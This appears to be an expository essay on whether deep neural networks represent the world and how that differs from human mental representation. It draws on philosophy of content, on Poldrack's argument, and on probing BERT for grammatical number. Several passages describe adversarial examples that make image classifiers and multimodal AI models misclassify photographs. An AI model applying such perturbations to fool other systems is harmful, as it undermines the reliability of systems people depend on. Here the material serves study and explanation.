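# Representation in deep neural networks and how it differs from human mental representation

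## What it means to say that a network represents something

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs are correct. Such networks sort photographs, translate and hold conversations. Their engineers routinely describe the networks' internal states as representations of the world, and psychologists and philosophers use the same word for the states by which people perceive, remember and think. It is not obvious that the word means the same thing in both cases. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a field split between researchers who think language-using networks have human-like capacities and researchers who see shallow pattern matching, with no agreed way to decide between them.

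One example illustrates what each camp has in mind. GoogLeNet, which Google researchers built in 2014, sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and does this well even for photographs it wasn't trained on. It labelled one picture of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then shifted the picture's colour values by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, choosing for each value the direction that would increase the network's error. The new picture looks the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints both images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a network misclassifies it. *Intriguing properties of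 neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had reported the effect a year earlier, and had also reported that a change computed against one network could make a second network fail, even one trained on different pictures.

GoogLeNet's success on new photographs would be hard to explain if nothing inside it tracked what pandas look like. But a change that no person can notice can make it label a panda as a gibbon, which should not happen if it tracked pandas the way a person does. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such classifiers have not learned the concepts behind their labels, and have built a "Potemkin village" that holds up only when the pictures are ordinary.

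Classifiers newer than GoogLeNet have the same weakness. For ImageNet, the same photograph collection, the best ordinary classifier that Bunzel (2026) lists in *VanillaBench* dates from 2022 and reaches 91.0% accuracy. Thirty classifiers trained to withstand small chosen changes averaged 73.1% on unaltered photographs, and 46.7% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps in 255. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that classifiers trained this way still draw the boundaries between categories in different places from people. Newer systems that handle both text and images can also misidentify what is in altered pictures. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 all reported sheep in an altered photograph of a motorboat.

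### How a network computes and learns

The smallest working part of a network is the unit. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

A common choice of *f* keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the first layer takes the colour values of the pixels as input. The last layer has one output per category, and a final step converts these outputs into percentages, such as GoogLeNet's 57.7%.

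An activation is the output of a single unit, or the list of outputs of a whole layer, for a particular input. Activations change with each input, while weights stay fixed after training. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* for distinguishing the two, because a network might store some content in its weights and carry other content in its activations.

Training sets the network's weights, which usually start as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless. For each example, a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the right answer. If a photograph shows a panda and the output for "panda" is low, the loss is high. Backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards through the layers, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and the program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After enough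 repetitions the network classifies well, though nobody has written a rule about black eye patches or round ears. *The New Associationism* (2026) credits the recent successes of AI to networks with many layers trained by backpropagation, and above all to a few designs, including convolutional networks and transformers.

Convolutional networks, such as GoogLeNet, are well suited to images. Their layers slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and compute a weighted sum at each position. For example, a three-by-three filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a patch of even brightness, the positive and negative terms cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, the sum is 3. Together, the sums form a map of where the picture turns from dark to light. Because the same nine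 weights are used at every position, the filter responds to such an edge wherever it lies. Training produces the filters automatically. Later layers apply further filters to the maps from earlier ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how early layers may come to detect edges, and later ones to respond to parts of objects and larger structures.

Most language models use a different design, the transformer. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. At every layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list by mixing in information from other tokens in proportion to their relevance. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the list for "it". The model is trained to predict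 the next token, so after "To be or not to" it should give "be" a high probability. Engineers then turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. Transformers can also process images, usually by using small patches of the picture as tokens.

Researchers have to examine a trained network to find out what it represents, because the training task explains what shaped the weights but not which internal states resulted. Similarly, the fact that eyes evolved because they helped animals to breed does not explain how an eye works. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot represent anything beyond them.

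### Vehicle, content and error

A fuel gauge illustrates most of the terms needed to discuss representation. The position of the needle is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. The content is what that position represents, such as the tank being half full, and it determines when the needle is right or wrong. If the float in the tank sticks and the needle stays at half while the tank runs dry, the gauge misrepresents the fuel level, because the vehicle occurs when its content does not hold. The error also helps explain why the driver went past the last filling station.

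A fuel gauge can be wrong because it has a function. Its makers designed it to indicate fuel, although the needle also depends on the float, the wiring and the slope of the road. Without that function, one could equally describe a needle stuck at half a tank as an accurate sign of "half a tank or a stuck float". Philosophers make the same point with a frog that has a neural state set off by flies and occasionally by bees. Millière and Buckner explain that if the content of the state is whatever causes it, then the content is "fly or bee", and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a bee. Theories of content disagree about how to narrow the content down, but they all aim to leave room for error. Egan's *How to think about mental content* quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske's reason, which is that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has anything close to meaning when it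 gets things right.

In a network, the obvious candidate for a vehicle is a pattern of activations across many units. Single units look less promising. Szegedy and colleagues found that individual units in the upper layers of image classifiers were no more meaningful than random mixtures of units, which suggested to them that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole.

A vehicle can also lose its content when it is moved from one network to another. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a pattern of activations derived from one language model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. The pattern reliably pushed Phi-3's output towards the neighbourhood of the original input, but the text Phi-3 then generated diverged from what the original was about.

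The panda case is ambiguous. The altered photograph produced activations in GoogLeNet that led to the label "gibbon". Those activations may have represented that a gibbon was present, in which case the network misrepresented the picture. Or they may have represented a fine pattern of pixels that tends to accompany gibbons in photographs and was present in this one, in which case the internal state was accurate and only the label was false. GoogLeNet's output is the same on either account, so choosing between them requires a principled way of assigning content and evidence about which patterns the activations respond to.

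### Two uses of the word "representation"

Engineers' use of the word seldom raises this difficulty. A representation in their sense, as Landau and Keren put it, is an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the loosest version, in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and an untrained network with random weights represents the photographs fed into it, since its activations differ from one photograph to the next. There is nothing wrong with this usage. It lets engineers compare encodings and ask which of them make a task easier, without needing a theory of meaning.

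Philosophers usually require a representation not only to carry information about something but also to be capable of being right or wrong about it. Baker and colleagues show the difference with glasses whose prisms flip the image entering the eye. Someone who has just put them on reaches left for an object on the right, and the natural explanation is that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. But the flipped image carries exactly as much information about the object as an ordinary one, and anyone who knew about the flip could work out the true position. Information alone therefore doesn't explain the mistaken reach.

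Neuroscientists' use of "representation" is closer to that of engineers. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, observes that neuroscientists use the term broadly and without controversy, whereas in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science it is highly controversial. Someone who reads that a network "represents" colour or grammar therefore needs to know which sense the writer means. In the loose engineering sense, the claim is true of almost any network that receives the relevant input, so critics and defenders have something to disagree about only if the writer means the philosophical sense.

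### What the human side of the comparison is

"Human mental representation" covers states of very different kinds, and a network might come close to one kind while having nothing like another.

Some mental representations are unconscious perceptual states. When a person reaches for a cup, the visual system estimates the cup's distance and width, and the hand opens to fit before the person thinks about it. These estimates can be wrong, as with the prism glasses, but people do not reason with them or report them. People can use concepts in far more ways. Someone with the concept of a panda can recognise one, think about pandas when none is around, and use the concept in thoughts that nobody has had before. Concepts also recombine in a regular way, so a person who understands "Jerry loves Paul", in Millière and Buckner's example, can also understand "Paul loves Jerry".

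To believe something is to take it to be true. Baker and colleagues give the example of the belief that all birds fly, which we can check against the world and find false. Beliefs normally persist over time, respond to evidence, and combine with desires to produce action. For example, a driver who believes the tank is nearly empty and wants to get home looks for a filling station.

Evidence about one kind of representation, such as a perceptual feature, a concept or a belief, is of little use in judging the others. An edge filter can be compared with an early stage of human vision, but it shouldn't be faulted for not being a concept. GoogLeNet's response to pandas can more reasonably be compared with the human concept. It falls short of that concept in at least one way unrelated to adversarial examples, because the network does nothing without a picture to classify and so cannot think about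 absent pandas. The question of belief hardly arises for an image classifier, but it does for language models, because they produce statements.

Whether networks represent anything, in the sense that allows for error, is thus a separate question from whether they represent things as people do. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank without having thoughts about fuel, and a frog may well represent flies without anything like the human concept of an insect. Millière and Buckner attribute a similar distinction about language models to the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein. On this view, there are strong reasons to think that the models have internal states which meet the main conditions for representation, but it remains debatable whether any of these states are full beliefs, partly because the models' answers are unstable from one prompt to another.

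Conversely, a difference from people does not show that a network represents nothing. The gibbon label is good evidence that GoogLeNet and people classify pictures differently, but weak evidence that GoogLeNet has no representations. On one reading, the network misrepresented the picture, and only something that has representations can misrepresent. The image of the Potemkin village makes it easy to move from the first conclusion, which is well supported, to the second, which is doubtful.

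Testing whether a network represents something requires a standard for representation, because without one no experiment can count as evidence for or against it. Experiments can then test whether the network carries information about a subject and uses it, then whether relations among its internal states mirror relations in that subject, and how abstract those states are. The next step is to find out which features of the input the states depend on. This leads to a direct comparison with people, which covers judgements of similarity, characteristic errors, the problem of features that networks use and people do not, and finally grounding, use and belief.

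## Choosing a standard for representation

Standards for representation differ mainly in what a system has to do with the information inside it. Baker and colleagues sort them into three levels. Level 1 is the loose engineering sense, in which any state that carries information about something represents it. At Level 2, the information must also bear on the system's goals and be in a form the system could use. At Level 3, the system must use it. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research. But anyone asking whether GoogLeNet represents pandas has to choose a level, since the answer can depend on that choice.

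### Information, usable information and used information

Level 1 rests on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the formula:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, the average surprise of learning its value. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average surprise that remains once *Y* is known. For example, if *X* is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and both are equally common, then *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. If a state *Y* inside a language model matches the subject's number 90% of the time, for singulars and plurals alike, then *H*(*X* | *Y*) is about 0.47 bits, and the state carries the difference, about 0.53 bits, of information about number. If it matches only half the time, it carries no information about number. At Level 1, any amount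 above zero makes the state a representation of number.

Level 1 counts a great many things as representations. The formula gives the same result when *X* and *Y* are swapped, so green leaves represent the sunlight that fell on them, and the sunlight represents the leaves. One state also represents many things at once. Some cells in the brain's first visual area respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and at Level 1 each of them represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a patch of texture. But Level 1 has trouble with some cases that most people would want to include. Someone who imagines a unicorn seems to represent one, but there are no unicorns for the state to correlate with.

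Level 1 also makes it hard to see what a network's layers are for. Processing a signal cannot add information about the world to it, so GoogLeNet's last layer carries at most as much information about pandas as the pixels do. At Level 2, the layers' purpose is obviously to put the information into a more usable format. The retina's output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. In later visual areas, a linear decoder, which just computes a weighted sum, can identify the object from the neurons' activity. Researchers often treat success with a linear decoder as the sign of a usable format.

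Whether information is useful or usable depends on assumptions about the system. The texture of a maze's walls is useful to a rat that wants to climb out, but not to one looking for the way to the cheese. Only someone with the key can read an encrypted file, and by the same reasoning a person's retina represents objects in a format usable by the one brain that can decode it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing at Level 2 determines which goals or which decoder a researcher should assume.

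Assuming a goal does allow a representation to be wrong, though. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that a brain area responds to these outlets exactly as it does to faces. At Level 1, the area accurately represents "face or face-like outlet". But if its task is to find other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake.

Level 3 also requires causal influence. In a standard experiment, a subject watches a cloud of moving dots and judges which way most of them are going. Many states in the subject's brain carry information about the direction of some dots, but perhaps only a few affect the judgement, and only those count as representations at Level 3. Evidence of this influence comes from interfering with the states. For instance, electrical stimulation of the brain's face area makes people see face-like shapes, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing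 other visual abilities.

The stricter standard has drawbacks. Level 3 excludes stored patterns that do nothing yet, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by ear without knowing what it means, even though the pattern will matter once they learn the language. A pattern's causal influence also does not determine what it represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives the snap at prey, but there is still debate about whether its activity represents "frog food" or "small moving object".

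At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representations, and which level they applied in their publications. Some had a higher level in mind than the one they applied, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that readers could misread this literature, because a researcher who writes "represents" may believe that the system uses the information but have evidence only that the information is there.

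### The disjunction problem

The frog debate and the puzzle about the frog that snaps at bees are instances of a general difficulty that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. It affects any attempt to read content off causes or correlations. In the version that Landau and Keren give, the animals are a dog and a horse, and the reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose that a state represents whatever reliably causes it.
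2. Dogs reliably cause a certain state, D, so D represents dogs.
3. In poor light, a horse also causes D.
4. This is reliable too, since the same horse in the same light would cause D again.
5. So D represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and when the horse causes D, D is correct.

D can therefore never be wrong, and more data on the correlation only makes the list of causes longer. A causal theory also gives no reason to say that D represents the dog rather than the pattern of reflected light or the image on the retina, which lie between the dog and D. Both are just as reliably connected to D as the dog is.

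Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state, it is certain to be so. A state D that horses sometimes cause therefore does not carry the information that a dog is present. To explain how D could still represent dogs, Dretske proposed that the learning period fixes its content. If only dogs caused D while the animal was learning, D represents dogs, and a horse that causes D afterwards causes an error. Fodor replied that a horse in poor light would also have caused D during the learning period if one had been present, so D was correlated with "dog, or horse in poor light" from the start.

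Almost the same dispute arises for networks. GoogLeNet's training set contained no photograph like the altered panda. The altered panda causes an error if the photographs in that set determine what the "gibbon" state is about, but not if the photographs that would have produced the state determine it.

In Fodor's own solution, a thought is about the cause that its other causes depend on. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) gives the example of a person who thinks "zebra" on seeing either a zebra or a mule painted to look like one. The painted mule prompts the thought only because zebras do. If zebras stopped prompting it, painted mules would stop too, but a person who learned to spot the paint would still recognise zebras. The thought is therefore about zebras, and thinking "zebra" on seeing a painted mule is a mistake.

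On Fodor's account, what the gibbon label represents depends on which reading of the altered panda is right. If GoogLeNet tracks the look of gibbons, the panda is misrepresented, like the painted mule. If it tracks a fine pattern of pixels, and photographs of gibbons produce the label only because they tend to contain that pattern, then the label's link to gibbons depends on its link to the pattern, and the state is about the pattern.

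### Function, history and Swampman

Most current answers to the disjunction problem appeal to function instead. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and Dretske developed in the 1980s, extend this idea to internal states. On these theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the animal to deal with, and the history of the species fixes that function. If catching flies kept frogs alive, the frog's state represents flies, and a bee that triggers it causes an error, however often this happens.

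A state's function narrows down what it represents, but can leave more than one candidate. Karen Neander argues that a toad's visual states have the function of responding to small, dark, moving objects, and so represent such objects. On this view, a toad that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet has not misrepresented anything. On Millikan's view, the toad has misrepresented the pellet as food, because snapping benefits the toad only when food is present. The two philosophers can agree on every fact about the toad's evolution and behaviour and still disagree about what its visual states represent. Suppose that GoogLeNet has units that respond to a pattern of pixels that usually accompanies gibbons. Reasoning like Neander's implies that these units represent the pattern, while reasoning like Millikan's implies that they represent gibbons.

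Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a network's training history can take the place of the ancestry it lacks. Training keeps the configurations of weights that lower the loss, much as natural selection keeps the traits that help animals survive. They concede that mutations are random, whereas training always adjusts the weights in the direction of lower loss. They do not think this difference matters, because both processes establish a goal and therefore a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

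Poldrack applies this reasoning to the panda. GoogLeNet's engineers specified its function, which is to minimise errors in classifying photographs. Relative to that objective, labelling a panda "gibbon" is an error, and there is no need to consider whether the state means "gibbon, or altered panda". This is convincing for the label but less so for the activations that led to it, since the objective covers only the final answer. Training shapes the earlier layers in whatever way improves that answer, and it may have given some units the function of detecting fine pixel patterns. Those units would have worked correctly on the altered panda.

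With language models, even the objective is in dispute. Predicting the next token is a task about text, so it's not obvious how it could give a state the function of tracking anything outside text. Millière and Buckner report one answer proposed by Mollo and Millière, that later training on people's preferences can select for states that track the world.

The best-known objection to grounding content in history is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles an exact physical copy of a living person. Swampman walks and talks as the original does. But neither evolution nor learning produced its brain, so on a classical teleosemantic theory its states have no functions and represent nothing. Many people find that hard to believe, because Swampman seems to recognise its friends.

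A network could be in the same position if, by an extremely unlikely accident, its random initial weights were identical to those of the trained GoogLeNet. The two networks would give the same outputs for every photograph, but on the classical theory only the trained one would be wrong about the altered panda. Measuring activations could not distinguish them, so someone who adopts a historical standard also has to consult the training record. This is a minor drawback for real networks, since nobody doubts that they were trained.

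Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) still appeals to history, but requires much less of it. Shea accepts that Swampman represents nothing at first and argues that its states acquire content once it acts, gets feedback and settles into habits that work. In his general theory, a system has a task function when it reliably produces some outcome across varied conditions, and does so because of evolution, learning, design or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. A state represents the condition that explains how the system produces that outcome, and the state can either correlate with the condition or match its structure.

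Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that gets to a bird feeder whatever obstacles are in its way. The muscle movements differ every time, so an explanation in terms of muscles and nerves would have to explain each case separately. The hypothesis that the squirrel represents the feeder's location explains all of the cases.

Shea's theory suits networks well because training counts as learning from feedback. It also ties representation to success, in that accurate states explain why the system succeeds and inaccurate ones explain why it fails. Yetman objects that a state can represent something even if the behaviour it guides always fails. A person who misaligns a map of Toronto with a compass will get lost every time, but still has a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore requires only that the state make robust behaviour possible, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. The objection works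 for a map because its makers have already settled what it shows, but it is weaker for a state inside a network. Training would normally change a state that kept producing wrong answers, and without some record of success, it is unclear what would give the state its content.

### Structure, and the job of a representation

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey instead asks whether the state does a job that deserves the name "representation" at all. Beta cells in the pancreas respond to the level of sugar in the blood. Describing them as sensors that trigger the release of insulin explains everything they do, and saying that they also represent blood sugar adds nothing to the explanation. Ramsey calls them receptors, and argues that much of what neuroscientists and the builders of early neural networks called representation was of this kind. By 2017, Ramsey's complaint was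 broader. Yetman quotes Ramsey's remark that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", because researchers called every step between a network's input and its output a representation.

A map is a clear case of representation. The distances between marks on the paper match the distances between places, and a traveller can use the marks to work out a route that nobody has drawn. Structural theories of mental representation are modelled on cases like this. According to these theories, a set of internal states represents a subject when relations among the states mirror relations among the things in the subject. For example, if the states for orange and red are closer together than the states for orange and blue, they mirror part of how colours resemble each other.

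Experiments can show whether networks contain such correspondences, but finding one would not by itself establish what the states are about. Ten states that form an ordered line match ten temperatures, ten ages or ten prices equally well. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that different subjects can share one pattern of relations, and conclude that structure has to work together with other conditions. Landau and Keren make the related point that when networks organize their inputs in similar ways, we cannot tell from the similarity which of the many things that correlate with the states provides their content.

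Some philosophers also expect a representation to be decouplable, meaning that it works when its object is absent, as a map of Toronto does in Montreal. Poldrack argues that brain states meet this standard, citing an experiment in which researchers used light to activate chosen cells in a mouse's visual cortex and the mouse behaved as if it saw a pattern that was not there. He notes the possible objection that the experimenter, rather than the mouse, produced the state. This objection matters for networks because engineers can set a network's activations to any values and watch the output change, so almost every state with any influence on the output would pass an equivalent test. GoogLeNet's states could pass such a test even though GoogLeNet can't think about absent pandas.

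### Conditions that experiments can check

Philosophers wrote most of these theories with animals in mind. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns their requirements into criteria for parts of a language-processing network. By these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, later parts of the network use that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

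Millière and Buckner show how this would work for grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should continue with "are". To check for information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. To check for use, they remove the information about number, leave everything else in place, and see whether the model starts to produce verbs that disagree with their subjects. To check for misrepresentation, they look at a sentence where the model uses the wrong verb form, such as a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe classifies the activations as plural, and shifting them towards singular corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from the model representing the subject as plural.

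This last check improves on the panda example, where nobody could tell whether an internal state was wrong or only the label. But it still requires a theory of content, because calling a state "wrong about the subject" assumes that the state is supposed to track the subject. In most simple sentences the subject is also the first noun, so a state that tracked the number of the first noun would look much the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites Harding's finding that one popular method for erasing information fails to separate the intended content from rival content that accompanies it.

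Yetman proposes four conditions for representation, and the capacity for error is not one of them. The state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so makes robust behaviour possible, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Someone who can only use a map of Toronto to mop up milk is not exploiting the information it carries. The map also carries information about the ink in stock at the printer's, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing its owner does has to do with ink. Yetman holds that the four conditions are together sufficient for representation, but leaves open whether all of them are necessary.

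Goldstein and Levinstein use a broader set of conditions, one from each of the main philosophical traditions. The condition from Fodor, which the other lists lack, is that the states must interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Each condition on its own would admit things that few people regard as representations.

| Condition | What a state has to do | What would pass on this condition alone |
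|---|---|---|
| Information | Carry information about its subject | Heart rate, green leaves |
| Causal power | Affect what the system does | Any step between input and output |
| Ordinary reasoning | Combine with other states much as beliefs do | Consistent reasoning with symbols that refer to nothing |
| Matching structure | Stand in relations that mirror those in its subject | The same states, taken to be about any subject with the same pattern |
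| Selection | Owe its information to evolution, training or a similar process | Beta cells in the pancreas |

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that large language models meet all five conditions, citing evidence from models ranging from a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They add that some results count against this, and that several of the conditions can be met to varying degrees, so even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of them slightly. They think the case for language models is much stronger, but they do not name a point at which representation begins.

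The checklist is useful because it does not depend on any one theory. A sceptic who accepts only structural theories, for example, can go straight to the row on structure. But the checklist is informative only if the same state passes each test for the same content. Otherwise, a network could get a tick in every row even though no single state had passed more than one test. One experiment might find that the network carries information about colour, another that it uses information about grammar, and a third that its states for compass directions have the right structure.

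### Representation as a gloss

On a deflationary view, there is no deep fact for the conditions to capture. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that talk of content is a gloss on a scientific theory, not part of the theory. The theory describes which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how. The gloss redescribes the results in terms of edges or flies, so that people can see how the computation helps the animal in its usual surroundings. The best gloss depends on what someone wants to explain. "Frog food" is apt for explaining how frogs survive, and "small, dark, moving thing" for explaining what their eyes can distinguish, so on this view we need not decide which of the two the frog really represents.

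Because there are several useful notions of representation, Baker and colleagues see little point in asking which is the real one. They add that whether a system has the structure a given account attributes to it is still a factual question. A sceptic can go further and do without talk of representation. Poldrack acknowledges that neuroscientists studying movement have learned more by treating the brain as a dynamical system, whose states evolve according to equations, than by asking what those states represent.

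Adopting the deflationary view would not change the result of any experiment on a network, and researchers could still ask what information a network carries and how the network uses it. But there would no longer be a single correct answer to whether GoogLeNet misrepresented the panda or accurately detected a pattern of pixels. Egan developed the view for theories of human and animal cognition, so it applies to brains as much as to networks. It therefore doesn't support the claim that people really represent the world and networks only seem to, which would require some further difference between the two.

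### Poldrack's argument that successful networks must represent

The opposite view is that representation is unavoidable for anything that copes with a complicated world. Poldrack argues for it with a greyscale photograph of a cat, Coco, wearing a hat. The photograph measures 1,434 by 1,076 pixels, which is 1,542,984 in all, and each pixel can take any of 256 shades of grey. The number of possible images of this size is

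$$256^{1{,}542{,}984}$$

which has about 3.7 million digits. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

By 2020 image classifiers did well at naming the objects in photographs they had never seen, so they must have been doing something other than memorising the right answer for each image. Memorising would be the simplest method, but it would require learning 256 answers for one-pixel images, 65,536 for two-pixel images, and far too many for images the size of Coco's. Computer scientists call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Poldrack put the size of deep networks at only tens of millions of adjustable numbers, too few to store an answer for every possible image.

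Poldrack's explanation starts from physics. Nearly all possible images look like the static on an old television, and the world produces only a tiny, orderly fraction of them. Nearby points tend to affect each other more than distant ones, objects stay the same when they move or turn, and large things consist of smaller parts. A system designed to assume such regularities has far less to learn. Convolutional networks build in several of these assumptions through small filters, shared weights and stacked layers. Computer scientists call such built-in assumptions inductive biases. If the biases fit the world, the network can learn to map the enormous space of images onto a much smaller one in which Coco, Coco turned by three degrees and Coco shifted by three pixels are close together.

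Poldrack concludes from this that any system that behaves intelligently must contain internal states that reflect the structure of the world and help cause its behaviour. In both networks and brains, such states play the role Ramsey describes and so count as real representations. The claim covers only subpersonal representations, which are states of parts of a system, such as distance estimates in human vision, rather than the beliefs of a whole person.

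Poldrack acknowledges the networks' shortcomings. VGG19, one of the best classifiers of 2014, gave the photograph of Coco a 19% chance of showing a Siamese cat and a 10% chance of showing a bath towel. A commercial system from 2019 returned "cat" with 99.5% confidence, but Poldrack still says that networks of that time had important limitations in matching how people generalise. Phrases such as "floppy-ear detector" do not fully capture what a unit does, because only its numerical weights define its function. Adversarial examples show that the regions for different categories can become tangled, so that a picture of a panda falls in the region for gibbons. Poldrack also leaves open whether the account of error that works for object recognition will extend to more abstract concepts.

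The argument is strong against the idea that these networks simply look up stored answers, but it doesn't show that a network that generalises also represents. A system can generalise without either memorising every possible image or having states that reflect the world's structure. For example, a program could store 60,000 labelled pictures of handwritten digits and give each new picture the label of the stored one whose pixel values are closest. The pictures have 784 pixels, so the number of possible ones is again astronomical. The program nevertheless labels well over 90% of new digits correctly, because two handwritten sevens tend to resemble each other pixel by pixel. Its bias fits the world, but that bias is in the rule for comparing pictures, and nothing inside the program corresponds to a loop, a stroke or any other part of a digit.

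Poldrack could reply that the stored pictures and the rule together reflect the structure of handwriting, and so represent it. That would save the argument by weakening its conclusion, since the program is close to what sceptics have in mind when they deny that networks represent. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who grants that language models produce new text but holds that they do so by interpolation, handling new cases that are similar enough to those in training. This sceptic already expects success on new inputs, so such success doesn't refute the position. Evidence against it would have to come from success on cases unlike those in training, or from examining directly how the network reaches its answers.

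A network can also fit the world without representing it. A filter that uses the same weights at every position suits a world in which a panda is still a panda on the other side of the picture, but the network need not have a state that represents this fact. Baker and colleagues give an example from robotics, in which the right leg shape lets a robot cross many kinds of rough ground without representing the ground's texture. Similarly, some of a network's success may come from its architecture rather than from anything its activations represent.

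Even where the activations reflect some structure, the argument does not establish which structure that is. A pattern of pixels that people can't see may be a reliable way to recognize pandas in new photographs if it accompanies pandas in all of them. GoogLeNet could have overcome the curse of dimensionality by using such patterns, without having any state about pandas as people know them.

The conclusion is also weak because very simple systems can meet Poldrack's standard. To exclude beta cells, Poldrack says that real representations must share structure with what they represent, not just respond to it. But a beta cell that responds more strongly to more sugar does share a simple structure with the sugar levels, because its responses follow the same order. A straight line fitted to house prices has just two adjustable numbers, and it also generalises to new houses because prices rise with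 floor area. If these count as representing, the word tells us little about a network. Poldrack would not object to some of this, since the argument is meant to cover fruit flies, whose eyes have about 5,600 light-sensitive cells. But a conclusion that holds for every creature and machine that copes with new situations cannot show that networks are like people in any more interesting respect.

### A workable standard

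Poldrack's argument gives reason to expect useful internal states in a network that does well on new photographs, but it does not identify a particular state, establish what that state represents or explain how it could misrepresent. Harding's criteria and Shea's account of function together supply what is missing. A pattern of activations represents pandas if it meets three conditions. First, it carries information about pandas. Second, the network relies on that information, so changing the pattern changes the output as we would expect if the pattern represented pandas. Third, training shaped the pattern because tracking pandas improved the network's answers.

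The condition about training makes error possible, but it is also the hardest to establish, because tracking a pattern of pixels that accompanies pandas might have improved the network's answers just as much as tracking pandas. Matching structure is valuable evidence, since few rival contents would fit a rich set of relations, but it should not be required, because a toad may represent its prey with little more than an on-off signal. Ordinary reasoning is a better test of whether a state is a belief than of whether it is a representation.

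By this standard, an untrained network represents nothing, and heart rate does not represent excitement, assuming that nothing in the body relies on it as a sign of excitement. Beta cells do represent blood sugar, because they carry information about it, the body relies on that information, and evolution shaped them for that purpose. Ramsey would take this as a reason to want a stricter standard. It could require a rich match in structure between a representation and its object, or states that the system can produce on its own when the object is absent. The second requirement would rule out GoogLeNet regardless of experimental results, along with much of early human vision.

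## Showing that a network carries and uses information

Grammatical number is a good test case for Harding's criteria because a network's choice of verb shows whether it has kept track of the subject's number, as with "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Much of the work on grammatical number concerns BERT, a transformer released by Google in 2018 that fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. The version in these experiments has 12 layers, each producing a list of 768 numbers for every token.

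### Reading number off the activations

Researchers run thousands of sentences through the network, save the activations at one layer and one position, and label each sentence as singular or plural. They then train a probe on these examples, usually a linear one:

$$p(\text{plural}) = \sigma(\theta_1h_1 + \theta_2h_2 + \dots + \theta_{768}h_{768} + b)$$

The *h* values are the activations, θ and *b* are the probe's learned weights, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model's weights stay fixed.

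A probe with 768 weights can fit chance patterns in its training sentences, so researchers test it on sentences it has not seen. A probe that passes this test has not merely memorised its training sentences, but it may still be detecting whether the first noun, rather than the subject, is singular or plural. The test set should therefore include sentences like "Behind the cabinets, the key is missing", where the first noun is plural but the subject is singular.

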